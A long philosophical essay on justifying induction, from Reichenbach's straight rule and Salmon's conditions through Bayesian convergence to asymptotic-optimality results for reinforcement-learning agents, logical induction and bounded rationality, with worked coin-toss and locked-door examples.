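The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* explains that Reichenbach distinguished "descriptive" from "inductive" simplicity. Descriptive simplicity helps us choose between two ways of saying the same thing, such as giving a length in metres or in yards, where only convenience is at stake. Inductive simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses that differ in content, when we believe the simpler one is more likely to be true. Reichenbach appealed only to descriptive simplicity, since he could not assume at the outset that simple hypotheses tend to be true.

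Salmon replied that both kinds of simplicity apply to statements rather than rules. And even if we extend descriptive simplicity to rules, the convergent rules are not equivalent. After any number of tosses, some of them will still disagree by more than, say, 0.1, because we can always find a rule whose correction is still large. Suppose that after 1,000 tosses someone offers to sell a ticket for 80 pence that pays a pound if the next toss is heads. A person who uses an estimate of 0.9 as the chance of heads should buy it, but a person who uses 0.6 should not. Salmon's objection seems to me to rule out treating the choice between rules as a matter of convenience.

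The appeal to risk also fails. Any limit from 0 to 1 is compatible with the first 1,000 tosses, so an estimate of 0.6 could be wrong by as much as 0.6. An estimate of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error, whatever the tosses were. If risk means worst-case error, then minimising it means ignoring the data. If risk means expected error, then minimising it requires knowing which limits are more probable, and Reichenbach's argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

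Briesen defends the straight rule as more fundamental than other convergent rules, because they work only by gradually approaching it. But the difference between any two convergent rules' estimates shrinks to zero, so the straight rule also approaches the others. The limit is defined in terms of observed frequencies, which the straight rule uses as its estimates. That makes it the natural rule to describe first, but it does not bring its estimate after 1,000 tosses any closer to the truth.

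Reichenbach also answered the complaint about the long run by introducing a "practical limit", which the frequency comes close to within a number of observations that people can make. If the frequency of heads is near its limit from the 10,000th toss onwards, so is the straight rule's estimate, while the rule that adds 0.3 is still far off. This excludes enormous delays, but it does so by adding a deadline, and a rule that estimates 0.9 after 1,000 tosses and becomes the straight rule at the 10,000th still meets the deadline.

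### Conditions on the estimates themselves

Salmon tried to narrow the class by restricting the estimates a rule may give at every stage. His "normalising conditions" require that no estimate be negative and that the estimates for all the possible outcomes add up to 1. For example, after 600 heads and 400 tails, a rule that adds 0.3 to the frequency of every outcome gives 0.9 for heads and 0.7 for tails. These add up to 1.6, so the conditions exclude the rule. In 1956 Salmon showed that the conditions exclude a large class of Reichenbach's convergent rules.

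They do not exclude a rule that adds an amount to one outcome's value and subtracts the same amount from another's. Suppose the rule adds 0.3 to the outcome whose name comes first in the alphabet and subtracts 0.3 from the other. An English speaker gets 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. In Italian, heads is *testa* and tails is *croce*, so an Italian speaker with the same evidence gets 0.3 for heads and 0.7 for tails. Salmon's second requirement, "linguistic invariance", forbids this. It requires our inferences to depend on the content of the evidence, not on the language in which we state it.

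The requirement also counts against less obvious rules. Suppose a rule adds 0.3 to the observed frequency of the most common outcome and subtracts the same amount, in equal shares, from the others. If 1,000 tosses give 600 heads and 400 tails, the rule assigns 0.9 to heads and 0.1 to tails in any language. But we could also record whether the head on the coin points north or south. If each happened 300 times, tails becomes the most common outcome. The rule then assigns 0.7 to tails and 0.15 to each kind of heads, so heads as a whole gets 0.3 instead of 0.9. Salmon argues in *On Vindicating Induction* (1963) that the alternatives to the straight rule lead to contradictions in this way.

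A short derivation shows how strong such conditions are. Suppose that the number of tosses, n, is fixed and that the estimate for an outcome depends only on m, the number of times it has occurred. Let g(m) be that estimate.

1. If we merge two outcomes into one, their estimates must add up, so g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). It follows that g(0) = 0.
2. Describe the tosses so finely that each is an outcome of its own. The n estimates are all g(1) and add up to 1, so g(1) = 1/n.
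3. An outcome that has occurred m times combines m of these, so g(m) = m/n.

This is the straight rule. It follows from the conditions on the estimates alone, without any appeal to convergence in the long run.

They may also be too restrictive. After a single toss that lands heads, the only estimate they allow is 1, and many people would think an estimate closer to one half more sensible.

The straight rule does not satisfy linguistic invariance on its own either. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and, in Goodman's sense, "grue", so applying the rule to each word gives incompatible predictions about later emeralds. Christopher Hitchcock (2017), in *Introductory Essay*, notes that Salmon thought his own defence of induction had to include a solution to this riddle. Salmon's solution restricts the words to which we may apply the rule. Convergence cannot justify that restriction,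 since someone who applies the rule to "grue" will also find the limit if there is one.

### What Hacking found in the conditions

The derivation assumed that only the number of heads matters, not their order. Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, made this assumption explicit in 1965 and 1968. He proved that three conditions together are necessary and sufficient to single out the straight rule among the convergent ones. Two are stronger versions of Salmon's requirements. The third is symmetry, which requires the estimate to stay the same if we rearrange the observations.

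Without the third condition, symmetry, Salmon could not exclude a rule that uses only the last 100 tosses until the billionth toss, and the whole record after that. Suppose that 90 of the last 100 tosses were heads, among 600 heads in all. The rule gives 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. These values add up to 1, and neither translation nor a finer description changes them, because they are real frequencies from part of the record.

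Whether we should ignore the order depends on the process. We should for an ordinary coin, but the last 100 products of a machine that is wearing out may be a much better guide than its first 900. Symmetry is therefore a factual assumption for anyone who, like Salmon, thinks that probabilities are frequencies and that we can learn them only from experience. Reichenbach's argument was meant for a person who has not yet made any inductive inferences, and who therefore has no such facts to draw on. Salmon conceded in 1991 that we are not entitled to assume such facts.

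He then proposed to treat symmetry as a hypothesis that we adopt provisionally and test later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he based this on Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists arrive at a claim and how they justify it. A statistician might sensibly compare the first 500 tosses with the last 500 before deciding that order makes no difference. But she needs another inductive inference to conclude from this comparison that order will make no difference to later tosses. Infinitely many convergent rules are available for that inference too, including one that gives no weight to signs of a trend until the billionth toss.

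So Salmon's two conditions exclude many arbitrary rules, and together with symmetry they exclude every rival of the straight rule. But they do not do so for a reasoner who assumes nothing about the world.

### Opinions that merge

Bayesians represent a person's opinions as probabilities. The person starts with "prior" probabilities and, after each observation, replaces the probability of every hypothesis with its earlier probability conditional on that observation. Critics object that the priors may be arbitrary. Bayesians often reply that enough evidence will make the priors irrelevant, and several theorems support this reply.

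David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree about which events have probability 0, each must be certain that their predictions will eventually become as close as we like. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved that if the evidence would eventually distinguish the possible worlds, a Bayesian gives probability 1 to reaching the truth in the limit about each hypothesis in a formal language.

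These results allow the merging to take as long as we like. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6. One observer thinks the two equally probable, while another gives odds of 10^8,700,000 to 1 against 0.6. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, both multiply the odds in favour of 0.6 by

(0.6/0.5)⁶⁰⁰ × (0.4/0.5)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 560 million

The open-minded observer is now almost certain that the chance is 0.6, and the other is still almost certain that it is 0.5. If tosses keep landing heads 60% of the time, the second observer will need about a billion of them to consider the two hypotheses equally probable. Neither observer started by giving either hypothesis a probability of 0, so the theorems apply to both. The philosopher John Earman complained in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that such theorems give no rate of convergence.

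### A billion imaginary tosses

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a whole family of rules that differ in how quickly they respond to evidence. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), a number λ, from zero to infinity, fixes the rule. If there are k possible outcomes, and one of them has occurred m times in n observations, its estimated probability is

(m + λ/k) / (n + λ)

If λ is 0, this is the straight rule. Any larger finite λ in effect adds λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the outcomes. Their influence disappears as n grows, so every finite λ gives a convergent rule.

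Let λ be 10⁹. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimate for heads is

(600 + 500,000,000) / (1,000 + 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.5000001

If heads keep coming up 60% of the time, the estimate reaches 0.55 after a billion tosses and 0.59 after nine billion, which would take about 285 years at one toss a second.

An estimate of 0.5000001 may still be a good one. Someone who had watched a billion earlier tosses of this coin, half of them heads, would get exactly this figure from the straight rule. Someone who picks λ = 10⁹ without having seen any earlier tosses behaves as if they had that evidence. Their rule also converges and gives the same estimate, but they have no reason for it.

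Salmon's linguistic invariance does exclude the person with the imaginary tosses. If we count tails that point north and tails that point south as separate outcomes, k becomes 3 and the estimate for heads falls to 0.3333336, although the results of the tosses are the same. In 1961 Salmon used this requirement to reject every rule in Carnap's continuum except the straight rule. The argument therefore counts equally against moderate values such as λ = 2, which many people would find more reasonable than the straight rule after one or two tosses.

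A Bayesian can answer Earman by calculating a rate from a particular prior, but this does not help us choose between priors. A person with λ = 10⁹ is more than 99% sure, before the first toss, that the limit lies within 0.00005 of one half, so by their own calculation they need no evidence to be nearly right. A person with λ = 2, who starts out thinking all limits equally probable, expects to need thousands of tosses to come within 0.01 of the limit with 95% probability. If we judged people by the rates they calculate for themselves, we would favour the most dogmatic.

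### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) argues that the theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. They imply that a Bayesian must be certain of success, which he considers a kind of arrogance.

One of his examples concerns an endless sequence of 0s and 1s that someone reveals one digit at a time. The question is whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, that is, whether it eventually repeats the same block forever. For any Bayesian, Belot says, there is a rich infinite family of sequences that would prevent convergence to the truth. If the Bayesian is open-minded enough to be moved either way after any finite series of digits, we can construct such a sequence as follows:

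1. Show 0s until the Bayesian is at least 90% sure that the sequence repeats.
2. Show digits from a sequence that does not repeat until the Bayesian is at least 90% sure of that.
3. Go back to step 1, and continue in this way forever.

The Bayesian's opinion then never settles. No other method can answer this question correctly for every sequence, so failure alone is not a fault. Belot objects that the Bayesian, before seeing a single digit, must give probability 0 to the whole family of sequences on which the Bayesian method would fail.

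Bayesians can reply by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of one event happening from an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. The theorems depend on this rule, so a Bayesian who rejects it may doubt that convergence will happen. Others have looked for probabilities that are modest in this sense. But Gong and colleagues argue that the modest probabilities proposed by Adam Elga, and by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, are "deceptive", because they can approach certainty in a false hypothesis.

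*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* holds that most of the worry goes away if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations instead of infinitely many. A Bayesian then assigns high probability to being close to the truth after enough observations. This claim is more modest, but the probability is still the Bayesian's own, so the person with λ = 10⁹ can make it with more confidence than anyone.

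*Pride and Probability* measures a Bayesian agent's success without using the agent's own probabilities. The measure is whether the sequences on which the agent converges are "typical" in a topological sense, which depends on how finite series of data can continue. Success is typical for several natural classes of problem, but sufficiently complex classes include problems on which failure is typical. Belot's charge therefore has less force for some questions than for others. These results do not bear on the choice between λ = 2 and λ = 10⁹ for a coin, because both converge on every sequence that has a limit.

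### What the choice of a method needs besides convergence

Kelly (1991) wrote that Reichenbach's defence of induction had almost no philosophical following, but it inspired the learning theory that compares convergent methods by their retractions. It also inspired the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's "meta-induction", which applies induction to the success of competing forecasters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his method predicts a weighted average of the forecasters' predictions, giving more weight to forecasters that have outperformed the method itself. Whatever happens, its success rate approaches that of the best forecaster on a finite list.

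Suppose the list contains one forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.6 and another who always gives it 0.9. We score each toss by the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the first has lost 240 points and the second 330. Schurz's method has a worst-case bound on how far it can lag behind the better of the two at that stage. This bound excludes a version that ignores everyone's record until the billionth toss, even though that version would also match the best forecaster in the long run. Like the error bounds for prediction, it limits how badly the method can do by the 1,000th toss, which a guarantee of convergence alone does not do.

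Convergence is not even necessary for good estimates up to a given date. Suppose a rule gives the same estimates as the straight rule for a billion tosses and then 0.5 forever. It does not generally converge to the limit, but for those billion tosses it is as good as the straight rule, and if the limit is 0.6 it will usually do much better than the convergent rule that adds 0.3. Its flaw is that it eventually stops responding to evidence, so an error it makes then may last forever. That is a good reason not to adopt it permanently, but it does not help anyone choose an estimate at the 1,000th toss.

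Reichenbach was therefore right that the choice between convergent rules makes no difference to someone who cares only about the limit. Salmon also wanted a reason to give one estimate now, and the 1,000 tosses supply one only when combined with something else. One option is an assumption about the coin, such as that the order of the tosses does not matter. This can make 0.6 a better estimate than 0.9, but a critic like Hume will ask what supports the assumption. Another option is a preference for fewer retractions, which needs no such assumption but does not show that the present estimate is likely to be accurate. Pollock's interim rule is an example of the first option, because it lets the reasoner rely on defeasible reasons that are built in from the start. It can reject the extra 0.3 because no reason supports it, but only if his account of what counts as a reason is right.

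## Can an agent that must act rely on an asymptotic guarantee?

The guessing reasoner's 3,170 years of coin tossing do not affect its verdicts from stage N onwards. But an agent that acted on those guesses might do something before stage N that it could not undo. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards which actions to take, has theorems that bear on whether acting well eventually is worth anything to an agent whose early actions have lasting effects.

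### Two doors, one of which locks

Each morning, an agent in a corridor chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a workshop, where the agent receives half a unit of reward for the day before returning to the corridor the next morning. The right door locks behind the agent. In one possible world it leads to a pit, where the agent receives nothing forever, and in the other it leads to a treasury, where the agent receives one unit a day forever. The agent can find out which world it is in only by going through the right door.

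A common standard for such agents is asymptotic optimality. In every world under consideration, the agent's expected future reward must approach the most that any agent could expect from the same position.

| Conduct | Eventual shortfall if the room is a pit | Eventual shortfall if it is a treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | None | Half a unit a day |
| Goes right at some point | None | None |

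The surprising entry is the pit under "goes right at some point". Once the agent is in the pit, every course of action earns nothing, so whatever it does is the best it can do from there. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that their definitions count an agent as optimal even if it leads itself into an inescapable "hell", and they think this is probably unavoidable for any learner in a world with traps.

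An agent that always goes left fails the standard, because it falls short forever if the room is a treasury. The standard therefore requires the agent to go right eventually (with probability 1, if it chooses at random), though it may wait 10²⁰ days first. Since the two worlds look the same from the corridor, the agent must also go right when the room is a pit. This holds even if it is 99.9% sure of the pit, when going right is worth 0.001 units a day on average and going left is worth 0.5.

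We could instead compare the agent with the best it could have done from the first morning. Learning theorists call the total shortfall "regret", and they usually ask that regret per day shrink to zero. No agent can achieve this in both worlds. If q is the probability that it ever goes right, its long-run regret per day averages q/2 in the world with the pit and (1 − q)/2 in the world with the treasury. The larger of the two is smallest when q is one half, so an agent can minimize its worst-case average regret by tossing a coin on the first morning.

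If an agent cares less about later rewards, we can also calculate how much a late improvement is worth to it. Suppose it gives each day 99% of the weight of the day before. The first 459 days then carry more than 99% of the total weight. A lemma in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* implies that if two policies act alike for the first k days, their values at the start of day 1 differ by at most the share of weight after day k. An agent that guesses until day 10²⁰ and then acts perfectly is therefore worth almost exactly as much as one that guesses forever. Written as a decimal, the difference starts with more than 4 × 10¹⁷ zeros.

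The definition of asymptotic optimality avoids this result by restarting the weights each day, so that the agent on day 10²⁰ gives that day full weight. Otherwise, the value of every policy would shrink to zero and all policies would trivially converge. So the guarantee may matter a lot to the agent on day 10²⁰, though it is worth almost nothing to the agent on the first day.

### Which guarantees an agent can have

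Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two forms of the standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over its life so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. They ask whether an agent can meet either form of the standard in every deterministic world that a computer program could simulate.

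They prove that no agent following a fixed rule can be strongly optimal if it weights future rewards in a computable way. In one world, "up" always gives a reward of half a unit and "down" always gives nothing. After some day T, a strongly optimal agent in this world must never again choose "down" for a long stretch. A second world is the same except that a long enough stretch of "down" after day T unlocks a reward of one unit a day forever. The agent never chooses "down" for that long, so it sees the same rewards in both worlds and never discovers the better option.

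No fixed, computable rule can be even weakly optimal. Given such a rule, we can program a world that runs it, gives no reward for the action it recommends, and gives a reward of one for any other action. Putnam used the same trick against computable predictors.

The agent's patience matters too. Suppose it gives day k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so that on day t half of the remaining weight falls on days from 2t onwards. It may then have to explore from day t to day 2t to discover something worth having, and doing this repeatedly would keep its average too low. Lattimore and Hutter show that no policy is weakly optimal with these weights, but they describe a weakly optimal policy for weights that shrink by a constant factor each day. On day n, with probability 1/n, this policy begins a burst of random actions lasting about log n days. Otherwise it does what would be best in the first listed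 world that fits everything it has seen. No algorithm can find that world, so no machine can carry out the policy.

Eight years later, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that an agent can be strongly optimal if it chooses partly at random and does not become more far-sighted with age. Random choice lets the agent explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. If it explores on day t with probability 1/t, for example, it would explore only about 47 times on average in the first 10²⁰ days.

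Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Some discoveries require many exploratory steps in a row, and Inq decides again at each step whether to continue. If it committed in advance to long runs of exploration, its prospects would drop sharply each time it began one, and its shortfall would not converge to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's shortfall does converge to zero, but they give no rate and leave a bound on its regret to future work.

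### Why trying everything is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) then proved, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, that agents of this kind end up destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous worlds. They assume that no course of action in the true world leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. The corridor with the pit satisfies it, since nothing there yields more than half a unit of reward a day.

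Suppose that a strongly optimal agent keeps getting the chance to jump off a roof, but does so only three times in its endless life. The proof shows that this is impossible:

1. A program can simulate a world that matches the true one until the agent jumps for the fourth time and then gives it maximal reward forever.
2. The agent never jumps a fourth time, so everything it sees fits both worlds.
3. In the simulated world, each new chance to jump is a chance of maximal reward. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's actual prospects stay below that by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many of these occasions.
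4. Its shortfall in the simulated world therefore does not go to zero, so it is not strongly optimal.

The argument works for any number of jumps and for any computable sequence of actions. The agent must try everything infinitely often, as long as occasions for it keep recurring. If each attempt at something has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% for 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% for 1,000. With endless attempts, it is certain to be destroyed.

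The theorem allows one other outcome, in which destruction becomes "inaccessible", meaning that after some time no recognisable kind of occasion keeps arising on which the agent could destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They admit that the word would be odd for a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But an agent in the ordinary world can harm itself with many useful things (they mention that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous), so an agent that could never again seriously harm itself would usually have lost most of its ability to do anything else.

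For weakly optimal agents the result is slightly weaker. Either destruction happens, or opportunities for it stop making up a positive fraction of the agent's days.

Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to succeed in every world in the class, however improbable, including one in which the fourth jump leads to heaven. One might object that no sensible agent would take such a world seriously. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. To let an asymptotically optimal agent also decide never to jump, we would have to remove the strange worlds from the class, just as removing the treasury from the corridor example would make always going left optimal. The agent's safety would then depend on our having removed the right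 worlds, and we can't use the guarantee to choose them.

The danger is clearer with optimistic agents. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) prove in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that agents can become optimal in any finite class of worlds by being optimistic about which world they are in. In the corridor, an agent that acts as if it were in the best world it has not yet ruled out will go through the right door on the first morning.

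### Agents that stop exploring

An agent that maximises the reward it expects, given its present beliefs, may never explore. Sunehag and Hutter observe that such a Bayesian agent may never become optimal, even in a finite class of deterministic worlds to which it gives positive probabilities. For example, an agent in the corridor that gives the treasury a probability of 0.001 stays in the workshop forever and never finds out whether the room is a treasury.

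Cohen and colleagues work through a case without traps. One button always gives a reward of half a unit. A second gives nothing until some unknown day and one unit from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the second button never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its starting on day i, counting from day 0. It weights each day's reward at 90% of the previous day's.

On day 0, the second button pays with a probability of ¼. If the agent tries it once and then goes by the result, its expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875. This is more than the 0.5 it would get from the first button, so it should try the second. But if it tries the second button on day 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, even if we assume that the button pays at once if it ever pays. The agent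 should therefore go back to the first button and stay there, which means it would miss the change if the second button started to pay on day 1,000,000.

An agent can fail the asymptotic standard by making a reasonable decision. Cohen and colleagues regard refusing to explore further as reasonable when exploring might be dangerous. But the refusal is only as reasonable as the beliefs behind it, and an agent that never explores may keep bad beliefs forever.

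*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how bad they can be in the case of AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs all computable worlds roughly as Solomonoff's method weighs programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff's, its prior depends on the choice of universal machine.

Suppose that the right door does not lock and that the room behind it is a treasury the agent can visit daily. We want the agent to stay in the workshop anyway. We can give it a "dogmatic" prior as follows:

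1. Take ordinary universal beliefs, and let ε be a small number such as 0.01.
2. Add a world that matches those beliefs exactly for as long as the agent goes left, but pays nothing forever after it first goes right.
3. Give this added world a weight of ½, and the ordinary beliefs a weight of ε/2.

In effect, the agent is then about 99% sure that going right leads to hell. It expects at most 0.01 units from going right and about half a unit from going left, so it goes left. Its observations in the workshop fit the added world and the ordinary beliefs equally well, so it never becomes less sure. The same construction can keep the agent following any computable policy whose expected rewards stay above ε. For example, an agent that earns one unit for each correctly predicted bit could forever follow a rule that gets one bit in three right, although tossing a coin would get one in two.

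A bad universal machine can harm an agent more than it can harm a predictor. The machine that made Solomonoff's method treat 10²⁰ observations as coin tosses lengthened ordinary programs by about 10²⁰ bits, while the dogmatic machine, for ε = 0.01, lengthens them by only about seven. Seven extra bits would add at most about seven mistakes to a predictor's bound, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct the error that the same seven bits cause.

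Other priors produce agents that more closely resemble the guessing reasoner. If an agent cares only about its first m steps, an "indifference" prior makes every action in those steps look equally good. Its behavior then depends only on how it breaks ties, so it could choose every action by coin toss and still be optimal under its own prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

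We also cannot exclude these agents by requiring that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Whenever two policies act differently at some point, there is a computable world that rewards the first forever for its action there and punishes the second. Every policy therefore passes this test. The 2015 paper concludes that weak asymptotic optimality was the only proposed standard that was both attainable and non-trivial, but expresses doubt that it is a good one. An agent can meet it by entering a trap. To meet it any other way, the agent may have to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

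### Letting someone else explore

To avoid these dangers, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor, who may be human, choose the next action. They prove that in the limit Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a fairly weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

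If the mentor in the corridor always goes left, Mentee will never go through the right door while exploring. The rest of the time, it acts on its own beliefs. If it starts out 60% sure that the right door leads to the treasury, it will go right the first time it acts on those beliefs. Bad initial beliefs can therefore still put Mentee in danger, even though reckless exploration can't. Mentee is guaranteed to match the mentor eventually, but the guarantee sets no limit on how long that takes.

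A stricter rule would forbid any action that the mentor has not taken in the same situation. Cohen and colleagues report that Vanessa Kosoy studied such an agent in worlds with a finite number of fully observable states. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. In the corridor, it would never open the right door unless the mentor had opened it first. The rule is hard to extend to richer worlds, where the same situation may never occur twice.

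### Beliefs that run ahead of proof

The agents discussed so far lacked information about the world but had unlimited time to work out what their information implies. Pollock's reasoners don't have that time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the most ambitious asymptotic theory for such reasoners. The goal is a reasoner that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them.

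*Logical Induction* treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process lists theorems as it proves them. On any day, we can value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems listed so far do not rule out. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

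A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that satisfies the criterion a logical inductor, and they describe an algorithm for one.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears. After that it gains 50 cents a day, and its total profit grows without limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

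A reasoner can learn every theorem in the limit by assigning each sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues also want it to assign good probabilities before it finds one. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, that nobody can prove this in general, and that running it on the number n takes vastly longer than n days. For each n, let the nth sentence be that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when run on n. A logical inductor will eventually give each new sentence in this sequence a probability close to 1 by day n, long before anyone can check it. If the day-n price of a share paying $1 if the nth sentence is true were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and repeat this for an unlimited profit.

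Learning of this kind is called "timely", which means that for every margin of error there is a day N such that, on every later day n, the reasoner's probability for the nth sentence is within that margin of the right value. The definition places no limit on N, so a timely reasoner may be wrong about the first 10²⁰ sentences on the days when it should have learned them.

### Ruining the first 10²⁰ days

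Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a reasoner's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. They remark that a logical inductor would still be one even if we completely ruined its beliefs on the 23rd day. This is easy to see if each day's prices form a finite table, as they do in their algorithm.

Take a logical inductor and replace its prices before day N with coin tosses, a dollar for heads and nothing for tails. Suppose that some efficient trader exploited the result. We could then construct a second trader to exploit the original:

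1. The second trader does nothing before day N.
2. From day N onwards, it copies the first trader. If the first trader's strategy refers to the altered prices, the second looks them up in a finite table.
3. The first trader bought and sold a finite number of shares before day N, so those trades changed the value of its holdings by no more than some fixed amount.
4. The second trader's holdings therefore also have a floor and no ceiling.

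This contradicts the assumption that no efficient trader exploits the original. The coin-tossing version is a logical inductor, whether N is 23 or 10²⁰.

The logical induction criterion does exclude the other guessing reasoner, H, which tosses a coin about each new question it takes up. H takes up infinitely many simple theorems such as "7 = 7". Each time it takes one up, a trader can buy one share if the price is zero and none if the price is a dollar. The trader never risks any money, and about half the time it gets a share that will be worth a dollar once the proof appears, so its gains grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore stop guessing about easy patterns by some date, whereas the limit criterion lets a reasoner guess about new questions forever. This is an improvement, but the date can be arbitrarily late.

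Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm's good properties hold only in the limit or "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds)", and they call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

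"Logical Induction" also says that the algorithm does not make decisions, even about what to think about next. Suppose we attached it to the agent in the corridor, which has the building's plans and could work out from them, after a very long calculation, that the right door leads to a pit. During the ruined period, a coin toss may set the price of "the right door leads to a pit" at zero. The agent then goes through the door and falls into the pit, and its beliefs about the pit become accurate only some time after day N. The logical induction criterion allows this, whereas Pollock's rule of acting only on currently justified conclusions would have forbidden it.

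### Standards for agents with limited time

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a standard for decisions by agents that cannot work out everything their information implies. Roughly, the agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict. In a long series of similar choices, one hypothesis might recommend the left option on even days and predict a reward of 0.9. If the agent takes that option on an even day and gets 0.2, it has grounds to trust the hypothesis less.

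The theory is partly meant for games, where each player faces others who are trying to predict it. In that setting, assuming that a player knows every consequence of its information can lead to contradictions. The theory includes a "folk theorem", which is game theorists' name for a result about which outcomes repeated play can sustain. This one describes the strategies on which several such agents can settle.

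The requirement to keep testing suits choices that recur. It can't apply to the locking door, because the agent can test only once whether the door leads to a treasury. The requirement also doesn't exclude an agent that begins by guessing, because an agent can test every hypothesis infinitely often and still do anything in its first 10²⁰ decisions.

An older approach builds the time limit into the standard. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* contrasts "calculative rationality" with "bounded optimality". An agent is calculatively rational if its program would eventually compute the ideal decision, however late, and bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. Calculative rationality resembles the limit criterion. A program that tossed coins for 3,170 years before computing the ideal decision would be calculatively rational, but it would not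 be bounded-optimal if a better program could finish the calculation in a second. The paper also doubts, without proof, that simple calculatively rational designs are good starting points for approaching bounded optimality.

Bounded optimality can handle the locking door too, because an agent's score includes what it loses by going through. But we first have to specify the surroundings, including how probable the pit is. If we specify them badly, the best program for our specification may walk into the pit on the first morning. So this standard depends on the sort of assumption that asymptotic theories are meant to avoid.

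### What the theorems are good for

A defender of asymptotic results can say that they are meant to show which goals are possible and what it takes to reach them, not to certify an agent's first years. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no agent that follows a fixed rule can be strongly optimal, and later work on Inq found that random exploration removes this obstacle. Designers of learning agents can use that information even if the proofs don't establish when an agent will reach the goal.

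The defender can add that proofs of convergence often understate how well a method does. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose the traders in their proofs to make the arguments easy, and that a cleverer trader could exploit a reasoner's slowness sooner. A logical inductor must withstand the cleverer traders too, so it may learn faster than the proofs suggest. Lattimore and Hutter make a similar point about their negative results. The environment that defeats a computable agent is about as complicated as the agent and works against it at every step, and most real environments do not seem to be like that.

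Both points are fair, but neither makes the guarantee a reason to trust a particular agent now. A version of the algorithm that tosses coins for 10²⁰ days has the same guarantee as the original. To learn whether the original does better early on, we need experiments, such as the simulation in which Mentee beat its rivals, or a separate proof about its early behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter accept that in practice "we usually care about more immediate behaviour". They expect formal standards for immediate behaviour to be hard to find but worth the effort.

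The guarantee is most useful where the agent can undo its mistakes. Much of reinforcement learning assumes "ergodic" worlds, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose the pit releases the agent after 100 days. An agent that goes right once, finds the pit and never goes back loses 50 units, which hardly changes its average reward over a long life. It can therefore meet the requirement to try everything without ruining its long-run average.

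Even there, the guarantee permits a ruinous delay. An agent that decides by coin toss each morning until day 10²⁰ will spend about 99% of those days in this milder pit and average about 0.005 units a day, a hundredth of what it would get in the workshop. It will still be asymptotically optimal if it reasons well afterwards.
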